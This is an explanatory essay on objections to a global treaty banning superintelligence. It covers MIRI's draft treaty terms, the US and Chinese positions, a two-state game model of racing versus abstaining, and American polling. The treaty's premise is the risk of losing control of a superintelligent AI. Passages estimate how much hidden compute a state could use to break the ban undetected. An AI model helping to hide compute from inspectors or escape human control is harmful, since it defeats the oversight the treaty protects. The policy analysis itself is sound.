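# Political and ideological objections to a global treaty prohibiting advanced AI development

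## What a prohibition treaty would require of states

A prohibition treaty on advanced AI would require states to forbid AI development beyond a set limit, at home and abroad. The usual target is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Drafters of such treaties believe that developers do not know how to keep such a system under human control, and that losing control of it could lead to human extinction. They want a global ban because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and because a rival would soon catch up with a country that stopped alone.

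In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The signatories came from different political camps. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

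### The draft agreement of November 2025

A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes building superintelligence with present methods would probably be catastrophic, published a full treaty text of fifteen articles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would require each member state not to develop or deploy superintelligence and not to let anyone on its territory do so. That promise alone would be hard to police because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI system will be able to do before its developers train it. The draft therefore also limits things that inspectors can count, mainly training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

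The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and does not restrict runs below 10^22 FLOP. A developer planning a run between those limits would have to report it in advance, open its code and data to supervised review, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing before training began. This rule applies in every member state, so a laboratory in Nairobi or Munich would also need approval from both inspectors.

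The ceiling is below what developers had already reached. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above the ceiling in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but their owners could not improve them much, because a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of an existing model. The result would be closer to a freeze than a rollback. Exceptions could be made, even above the ceiling, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

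Counting operations works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold follows from the training limits. Under the drafters' assumptions (low numerical precision, half of peak speed), one H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that pace, a training run reaches 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the threshold could therefore run small experiments but would need a long time to break the ban.

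States would have 120 days to find their large chip clusters and move them to declared sites, and would have to accept continuous monitoring there. If inspectors could not establish what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could generally buy chips from one another, but each transfer of chipmaking machinery, even between members, would need the approval of the treaty's governing council. Exports of chips or machinery to non-members would face a presumption of denial. A state that stayed outside would therefore gain little freedom, because members would try to keep it from getting the hardware.

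Limits on hardware become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling would achieve what had taken about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the treaty's technical body classed as prohibited. Officials might interview people who used to work in the field and track where they were employed, and American and Chinese auditors might be placed inside selected organisations. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The drafters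 concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that nothing else would keep the limits effective in this case.

An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would run the system by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed on them. Other states in the treaty could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, and the Council might admit more states later. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where AI power lies and keeps decisions fast.

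A ban could be governed differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same 10^24 ceiling and the same 16-chip limit but gives the Executive Council fifteen seats. Five go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and all member states elect the other ten on a regional basis. Most decisions need a simple majority. A government that objects to the other text because it dislikes rule by two powers may have no objection to this one.

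The Council could demand more monitoring of a violator, require it to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that a state or company was breaking the limits in order to build superintelligence, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These would normally follow trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The text does not require the Council's prior approval, though the Council would review each action. Other members would agree not to treat a measured strike as aggression. All this would apply to members, non-members and states that have left. A departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The drafters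 say these exit terms go beyond what they readily find in earlier treaties.

They also acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, and cost industry and investors money. They think it would open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though fewer than the present course does, and they say the political will for it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft instead outlines a gradual route. It starts with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then moves to sharing information and jointly testing inspection methods before any binding limit.

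One assumption in the draft looks weaker now than when it was written. In August 2025 its drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by being run, so they restricted training and left ordinary use mostly free. They added that models able to automate a large part of AI development would require controls on use as well, which would be more invasive. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (2026) puts the share of Anthropic's software written by AI at over 80%, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. Writing code is a smaller task than directing research, but a treaty negotiated on today's facts might have to regulate everyday computing more than the 2025 text does, which would strengthen most of the objections to it.

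### The 2023 compute cap and the ControlAI campaign

Andrea Miotti wrote a shorter treaty two years before MIRI's, while at the company Conjecture. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts from the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and requires states to regulate AI systems above 10^21. It is harsher than MIRI's in one respect, because it bans the possession and use of systems above the ceiling as well as their development. Read literally, it would have required GPT-4 to be shut down, since by common estimates that model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

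In most other respects it requires less of states. They would report their own chip concentrations, but would also commit to negotiating a protocol for outside investigators. The treaty leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later talks. No pair of states has special powers. All parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, and suspected violators would go before the UN Security Council. The treaty has no counterpart to Protective Actions. One article commits the parties to work towards spreading the benefits of safe AI worldwide, but it specifies no sums or mechanisms.

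Miotti now campaigns through ControlAI, a non-profit whose argument is more political than technical. He made the case for an international treaty in the magazine *Persuasion* in June 2026, and again in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). ControlAI has shown a draft bill to congressional offices of both American parties. Miotti says it would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. He wants bilateral agreements with other countries to follow. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence domestically and oblige the government to champion an international agreement. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament have urged the prime minister,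 Andy Burnham, to support such a law.

The treaty drafts would ban more than the campaign's phrase "only superintelligence" suggests, which sounds like a narrow ban that would not affect ordinary users. Nobody knows how much training produces a superintelligence, and a state that waited to be certain would act too late. The MIRI draft therefore sets its limit on training far below the danger, at a level that also rules out the next ordinary general-purpose model. How much a country would lose under a ban thus depends on where negotiators set the limit, and a bill that defines the banned system by its capabilities has not yet set one.

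### Banning, pacing and testing

Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about measures milder than prohibition, such as pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI (the most capable general systems of the day) without forbidding it. More than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. According to Berliner Zeitung, "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to work with other states to develop the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary.

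On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* describes as a call for a global slowdown. The slowdown was meant to give safety research and safeguards time to catch up with capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call. Miotti replies that developing superintelligence more slowly leads to the same outcome.

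The two positions are closer than that reply implies, because the proposed bans are conditional. Under both the October 2025 statement and MIRI's draft, development could resume once certain conditions were met. The difference is that pacing lets work continue unless someone shows a reason to stop, while a ban halts it until the conditions are met, which MIRI's drafters expect might take decades. Both policies would still need many of the same mechanisms, since a state that slows down will want proof that its rivals have slowed down too.

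Mandatory testing would require less of states than either. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for compulsory tests before companies deploy a model, independent evaluation, common standards, and shared reports of serious incidents. UN member states would also explore a new institution to set standards and assist verification. Støre likened it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the text at its launch (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and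 the text is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out.

The organisers of the call decided against asking for a slowdown or a pause, the Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Signing it is therefore not evidence of support for either measure, let alone for a ban. Nor is signing the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, in which governments and AI companies pledged to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

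Some proposals combine a ban on certain activities with regulation of the rest. In a *Statement* (2026), Aguirre, who heads the think tank Future of Life Institute, asked every country to license AI companies and to halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.

### What governments have said so far

There is little evidence that any government favours a ban. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects remarks by eleven governments, from Barbados to Japan, during the General Assembly week of September 2026, and none of them asked for a prohibition. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, but the quoted remarks do not specify what it would contain. Aguirre's summary of the same week, which includes Western leaders, mentions calls for pacing and stronger controls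 but no vote on a ban. One week of speeches cannot prove that no government has ever proposed a treaty text, but as far as these accounts show, the formal moves towards a ban come from individual legislators such as Sobel, or Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who have announced a bill in the United States. British parliamentarians still have to press their prime minister, which suggests that his government has not adopted the idea.

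A government's view of a ban therefore has to be inferred from what it has said about weaker proposals, and refusals are the better guide. A government that rejects every international scheme to govern AI, as Trump's did at the General Assembly, has also rejected a ban, but support for a milder measure does not show whether a government would accept one. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that his country takes the calls for pacing seriously, and warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". His warning would apply with more force to a treaty run by two states, but his speech does not indicate whether Pakistan would accept a treaty run by fifteen.

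A state's reason for rejecting pacing may not apply to a ban, or vice versa. China's complaint that a slowdown serves to contain it was a response to pacing. A freeze that bound the Americans equally might weaken or strengthen that complaint, depending on who was ahead at the time. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly that his country would not surrender its technological future to "paranoia", and spoke of hospitals, schools and farms. Miotti would answer that a ban on superintelligence would not affect any of these. That answer is weaker under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because Nigerian services might come to depend on general models that nobody could then lawfully train.

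### Three kinds of objection

Objections to a prohibition treaty differ in what it would take to answer them. One objection is that stopping is unnecessary. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the idea of machines taking over, and that advanced AI is more likely to rescue humanity, for instance by designing vaccines, than to destroy it. On that view, a ban gives up protection against dangers that certainly exist. The dispute is about how likely catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at least that high. The MIRI draft leaves drug discovery unrestricted, so the vaccine example counts against a ban only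 if designing the vaccine requires a general model above the ceiling. New evidence about the danger might persuade someone who thinks it imaginary, but no change to the treaty's wording will.

Other objectors may accept that limits are wise but consider the terms unfair. They can point to the two-member Council, the need for American and Chinese signatures on other countries' training runs, and the refusal of chips to outsiders. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that a technology that affects every state needs rules that every state has had the chance to shape. Negotiators could respond to such complaints by offering the fifteen-seat council or a benefit-sharing article like that of 2023, although a few countries would still have most of the chips and skills.

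A third objection is that the enforcement measures are intolerable, whoever sits on the Council. They include foreign inspectors in private data centres, officials who question researchers about their work, and standing permission to bomb the facilities of a state that never signed. Some who object also fear that the state would become too powerful. A government can hold this objection while fully accepting that superintelligence is dangerous. Drafters could soften these provisions, but Scher and colleagues regard the open threat of force as central to whether the agreement would work, and a treaty without it would give each member less assurance that the others were complying.

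## Why the United States government rejects international limits

A prohibition treaty could hardly work without the United States, which is home to several of the leading AI companies and, under MIRI's draft, would hold one of the two founding seats on the Executive Council. Donald Trump's administration nevertheless rejects international control of AI in any form. Its officials tend to give two reasons without distinguishing between them. One is sovereignty, the claim that no outside body may govern American AI. The other is relative advantage, the claim that whichever country stops will lose to its rival, which for the United States means China.

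A treaty that held China to the same limits and let the United States verify China's compliance would remove much of the advantage argument. It would also strengthen the sovereignty argument, because China would want to verify American compliance too, and its inspectors would have to enter American data centres to do so.

Trump and his officials now use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, including products already on sale. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. When Trump and his officials reject controls on superintelligence, they are refusing international supervision of all AI, not replying to a specific proposal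 to ban systems smarter than humans.

### No outside body may govern American AI

In the same speech Trump rejected international control of AI outright, calling it a "globalist scheme". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated this position the next day at a Security Council meeting on AI. He said that the American people's representatives would make rules for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift towards global governance". He also said that the technology's rapid advance was "not a reason to pause its further development", the closest the administration came that week to addressing a ban. On 19 November Trump took the same position in Shenzhen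 before the leaders of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and said "we won't allow that to happen".

The Trump administration rejects international limits on AI because of a general doctrine about international bodies that is older than the treaty proposals. Trump told the General Assembly in 2018 that his country rejected globalism and embraced national sovereignty, as Proto Thema's *Donald Trump* records. In September 2025 he described globalism there as a concept that makes successful countries hurt themselves, although he was talking about migration and climate, according to The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025). Kratsios applied the idea to AI in the same week. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that he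 told the Security Council the United States rejected efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". MIRI published its draft treaty two months later, so the draft cannot have provoked the refusal. Better drafting of an AI treaty would not by itself satisfy people who hold this doctrine.

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a speech he gave in New Delhi in February, is the fullest statement of the government's reasons. Kratsios argues that AI rules "must be local" because they have to serve the needs of particular people, and that international schemes hand decisions to bureaucracies. He says that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. In his view, a country that joins an international scheme gets either an empty symbol or "a sacrifice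 of national self-determination". He compares AI with nuclear power, which he says could have been a foundation for abundance but was abandoned for decades.

The claim that rules should be local is persuasive for AI in schools or courts, where countries want different things, but much weaker for harms that cross borders. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* asks how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad engineered with AI's help, or from a cyberweapon that copies itself and adapts as it spreads. Complete control over American rules would not stop either one. If a government values sovereignty because it wants to decide what happens to its own people, it has some reason to want a say over foreign laboratories, and it will probably have to offer other countries a say over its own in return.

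Signing a treaty is also an exercise of sovereignty. The United States can ratify one only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and under MIRI's draft it could block the Council's decisions. These points partly answer the objection that outsiders would make American law, but they don't resolve the problem of inspectors. A Chinese official could refuse to approve an American training run, and the company would have no lawful way to proceed. The alternative draft, with fifteen Council seats and majority voting, would be more acceptable to states such as Barbados but less acceptable to the United States, which could be outvoted on most matters.

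The administration does not reject every commitment to other states. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that talks with allies about certain security threats were continuing, even though the White House opposed working with international bodies on AI frameworks (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from their talks contains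 this.

The White House, then, refuses a standing international body with authority over AI, which leaves some room for a bilateral agreement that creates no institution. But an unwritten promise about military decisions involves no inspection and requires neither side to give up any capability, so it is weak evidence that either leader would accept a ban.

### Russia's case for national control

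Russia took a related position at the Security Council meeting of 23 September. Alexander Repkin, its deputy permanent representative to the UN, said that human control is the main way to reduce AI's risks and that states set the specific forms of that control at national level (RAPSI, *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности*, 2026). Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports him as saying that states *should* decide these controls, but RAPSI's longer quotation reads more like a description of what states already do.

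Repkin spoke mostly about military AI. His examples of human control included limits on the types of target, where a system operates and how long it runs. He accepted multilateral dialogue if it was inclusive, took place between states and proceeded by consensus. He did not want the Security Council to lead it, because he expected Western governments to use their influence there to secure their own lead. The speech does not address a ban, though a consensus rule would let Russia block one.

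A year earlier, his colleague Dmitry Polyansky had told the Council that a race to outpace rivals in AI could bring "existential risks, like the arms race, to humanity". He added that it was too early for the Council to take up the question, according to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. Polyansky could thus acknowledge a possible existential danger while his government kept control of AI in national hands. The sovereignty argument is compatible with any estimate of the danger, unlike the argument from advantage.

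### Whoever stops loses to China

Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports that Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on social media the day before his General Assembly speech. In the speech, he said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has likewise argued that the country must not fall behind, but wants to keep the ability to intervene.

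These remarks support rejecting a treaty that binds both sides only if four premises are true: a lead in AI is decisive, rivals are likely to cheat on a ban, their cheating would go unnoticed until it was too late, and a catastrophe from AI is unlikely enough to be worth risking. Trump asserts the first and last. The American speeches of 2026 contain much less about cheating, but the argument depends on it, because if China kept to a ban, there would be no race for it to win.

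The slogan leaves unclear what the winner would gain. A lead would matter most if AI systems took over AI research, since a small advantage might then grow until no rival could catch up. But in his New Delhi speech, Kratsios told the assembled governments that complete technological self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country and that they could determine their own future using American components. If India can prosper by adopting technology developed elsewhere, coming second may not be ruinous. An American official could reply that India would be buying from a friend, while the United States would be depending on an adversary. That is a fair reply, but it means that the harm of coming second would stem from hostility between the two powers as well as from the technology. Nonzero adds that the more decisive a lead looks, the more reason the country in second place has to sabotage or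 attack the leader before the race ends.

The United States and China each suspect that the other would cheat on a ban. The American president has promised to "encourage" AI, "not rein it in", which gives Chinese negotiators grounds to expect secret American work. The fear has some precedent. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme.

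A secret AI project would need hardware that inspectors could look for. At the H100 speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, training a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, would take about 3,200 of these chips running for a year. They would cost about $100 million at 2025 prices. Any major state could afford them and might manage to hide them, so inspectors would have to account for chips from the factory onwards. The number needed would also fall each year as training methods improved. The premise that cheating would go undetected is therefore doubtful under strict controls like those MIRI proposes, but fairly strong under a treaty that relies on states to report their own chips.

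Trump has been bluntest in arguing that catastrophe is unlikely. He told the General Assembly that the people who now say AI will kill everyone are the same people who said "we'll all be dead in 12 years because of global warming", according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Mint adds that he attributed the warnings to the group behind what he calls "the Russia hoax". In 2025, an American representative had already listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among dangers to progress, according to the United Nations' summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

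Trump's argument is about who is warning about AI, and it misidentifies them. The day after his speech, Dario Amodei, whose company builds frontier models, warned the Security Council of "a risk to humanity as a whole". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the same company, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. These people could still be mistaken, and researchers agree far less about extinction from AI than about the human causes of climate change. Trump grants that AI has "some bad elements" that need watching. His administration evidently takes some of the dangers seriously, since it has arranged for frontier laboratories to test new capabilities, but it does not accept that these dangers justify stopping AI development.

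### A two-state game

A small model shows how much each of these premises matters. Two states choose whether to build superintelligence or to abstain. If neither builds, each gets zero. A state that builds alone gains W, and a state that its rival leaves behind loses L. If anyone builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that costs both states D. Suppose for now that two builders are equally likely to win and that a second builder adds no risk. One state's expected payoffs are then:

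| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | (1 − p)W − pD | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD |
| Abstain | 0 | −(1 − p)L − pD |

The advantage argument is sound in the case where the rival builds. The state then runs the risk of catastrophe whatever it does, so the catastrophe term, pD, appears in both payoffs. Subtracting the payoff for holding back from the payoff for building leaves (1 − p)(W + L)/2, which is positive for any p below 1. A state convinced that China will go ahead regardless should therefore build too, even if it thinks the technology very dangerous.

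If the rival abstains, the state creates the danger by building, so abstaining is better when pD exceeds (1 − p)W, or equivalently when p exceeds W/(W + D). With W = 1 and D = 9, the threshold is 10%. Below it, building is better whatever the rival does. If L is also 1, the two states then face a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if both stopped, yet each gains by breaking an agreement to stop. Above 10%, each state prefers to stop if it can trust the other to stop, but it lacks that assurance.

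Verification provides that assurance, and the model gives the level a state needs. In the model, c is the chance that the rival has signed the treaty but is building in secret. With W and L set to 1 and D set to 9, the table gives the advantage of building over abstaining in each case, and the highest value of c at which abstaining is still better.

| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Advantage of building if rival abstains | Advantage of building if rival builds | Highest tolerable chance of secret building (c) |
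|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.99 | none |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 | none |
| 12% | −0.20 | 0.88 | 19% |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 50% | −4.00 | 0.50 | 89% |

If a state puts p at 5%, no inspection of its rival would be enough, because the state would want to break the ban itself. At 12%, the inspectors have to be good. At 50%, the state should keep to the treaty even if it thinks its rival is probably cheating. The dispute therefore depends on p and on verification, but verification of the rival matters only to a state that already puts p above the threshold at which it would stop wanting to break the ban itself.

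These numbers are illustrative, and D = 9 is low for the death of everyone. A government that set D at 99 times the prize would stop at any p above 1%. But a high D has little effect on someone who thinks the danger is a hoax and puts p close to zero.

Trump's claim that the United States is far ahead also matters. Suppose the country had an 80% chance of winning a race. With the same values for W, L and D, if p is below about 6%, it would prefer an open race to a ban that everyone obeys. A president who believes that his country leads "by a lot" and that the warnings are a hoax would therefore turn down even a perfectly verified treaty. With equal odds and the same stakes, he would prefer that treaty to a race at any p above zero. On these numbers, the state that is behind should want the ban, although China's government objects to a slowdown for reasons the model leaves out.

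The assumption most open to challenge is that a second builder adds no risk. Two competing projects may each cut short their safety work, and if both finish, there are two chances for something to go wrong. If the risk is 10% with one builder, then on the same values abstaining becomes the better choice, even against a rival that is certain to build, once a second builder pushes the risk above 20%. If each project carries its own independent risk p, abstaining is better when p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. Above these thresholds the advantage argument fails on its own terms, because the added danger of joining the race outweighs the improved chance of winning. But if the winner promptly shuts the loser down, there may never be a second superintelligence, in which case building is again the better choice. Nobody has measured how much a rival project adds to the risk.

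### Would informed states defect?

MIRI answers the cheating objection by arguing that a state that understood the danger would not want to cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so building one amounts to suicide. It says that leaders who understood this would join a treaty and help enforce it because they would fear for their own lives.

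The model supports this when p is close to 100%. At 99%, a state improves its position by only 0.01 if it builds when its rival also builds, and worsens it by 8.9 if it builds when its rival abstains. Winning loses its meaning because the winner of the race almost always dies.

However, the reply assumes that every important government shares MIRI's estimate. The website concedes that a state might be reckless enough to build if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In the model, that state has an incentive to break the ban unless D is more than 19 times W. Convincing one government is also not enough, because a state that puts p at 20% but believes its rival puts it at 1% should expect the rival to cheat, and may build for that reason. Each government has to know what the other believes, and public talk of a hoax makes that harder.

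The website also compares the treaty with nuclear restraint. North Korea broke international law to develop nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. This example helps the objector, since the treaty would ban *building* something and North Korea did build the bomb. MIRI can answer that a bomb is fairly safe for its owner until someone fires it, while a superintelligence would be dangerous once built. That difference is real, but the argument again depends on a high p.

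For governments that remain unconvinced, the website proposes enforcement. A coalition of powers would make clear that it regards any attempt to build advanced AI as a threat to its members' survival, and would use force if necessary. Such deterrence can work even if states disagree about p. If detection stops the project and brings a penalty as large as the prize, a state that puts p at 1% and would gain 0.90 by building secretly should comply once the chance of being caught exceeds about 47%. If the penalty is three times the prize, the threshold falls to about 23%. Good inspection therefore reassures members who believe in the danger and deters those who do not.

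The American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, the precedent on offer, gives little indication of how anyone would punish the United States or China, because it was an attack by a great power on a much weaker state. The coalition that MIRI imagines includes both countries from the start. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, pointed to a closer parallel when he urged the two governments to start a dialogue like the one between Washington and Moscow at the height of the Cold War. Gulf News quotes him as saying that strategic rivals then came to see "the need to manage shared existential risks". Those rivals did not need to trust each other, but both accepted that nuclear war would be a disaster for them, whereas the American government does not yet accept that AI poses a comparable danger.

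### Dissent in Congress

Some American legislators support a ban on superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, under which nobody could lawfully build or release a superintelligent system. Common Dreams reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place and create a new cabinet-level agency. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called on Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence" and said that it could not wait until 2027.

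Other critics of the president want something short of a ban. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wants to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, which is closer to slowing development than prohibiting it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports his remarks and describes a Washington forum that featured both Sanders and Steve Bannon. Opposition to Trump's policy therefore extends into his own movement, but a ban would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

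A domestic ban also differs from a treaty because it would bind American developers whatever China did, which matters for the advantage argument. In the model, with p at 20%, stopping alone makes sense only if the chance that China carries on is below 56%. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants the United States to stop training new frontier models immediately and then negotiate a deal with China. Stopping first would show good faith but give up some bargaining power, since China would know the United States had already stopped.

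### What American voters want

Polls show broad support for restraint, though the level varies with the question. In September 2026 the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, which it described as a temporary pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligent programs. Overall, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, and 63% of Republicans were in favour. Because the question combined the pause and the ban, the results don't show how many respondents would support a ban alone. Politico asked that month only about pausing the development of more advanced models, and found 48% in favour of a pause and 31% in favour of continuing.

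*Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, looks less favourable to prohibition. The interviews took place between 16 and 18 September, and the margin of error was 2.5 points. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely, and more preferred to slow it down. This does not contradict the Data for Progress result, because stopping "AI altogether" is a much larger step than banning superintelligence. Most respondents also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, which shows that many of the people who want a slowdown also accept part of Trump's case.

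They may give that part less weight than he does. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate that competition highly, and about half of them thought AI was moving too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats.

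Voters also disagree about p. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of respondents to a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. These answers cannot be compared with the model's threshold, because a "high risk" could mean 5% to one respondent and 50% to another.

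The argument about China has not always persuaded the public. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, had YouGov survey 1,118 Americans, of whom 63% said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. The survey worded the "better us than China" argument in five different ways, and most respondents rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. The CBS result suggests that the argument has more support now, but the questions differ too much to establish a trend. The published accounts of these polls also mention no question about a verified treaty that would stop China as well, which voters who want AI to slow down but do not want to fall behind China might well support.

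## Why China calls a slowdown containment

In the two-state game, the country that is behind should want a ban, because a ban would end a race it expects to lose. China trails the United States in AI, yet Chinese officials, newspapers and scientists mostly met the American calls for a slowdown in 2026 with suspicion. Many saw them as containment, meaning one power's use of rules or trade controls to hold back a rival's rise. They reason that if the United States proposes a safety rule while blocking China's supply of chips, the rule is probably another way to hold China back, whatever danger the Americans cite.

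Nearly all the hostile statements are about pacing, and most respond to Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September. They do not address a treaty that would bind both countries. The Chinese government has been more guarded than the newspapers it controls.

### The government's own words

The Foreign Ministry's reply was mild. According to Global Times, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, took a question on 14 September about the calls to slow AI and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security. Guo answered that AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that he said fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance. He did not mention chips, accuse anyone of containment, or say that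 China would refuse to slow down.

According to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the commerce ministry was blunter, reportedly calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The quotation comes via the Global Times newspaper, so it is weaker evidence of policy than Guo's words at a public briefing.

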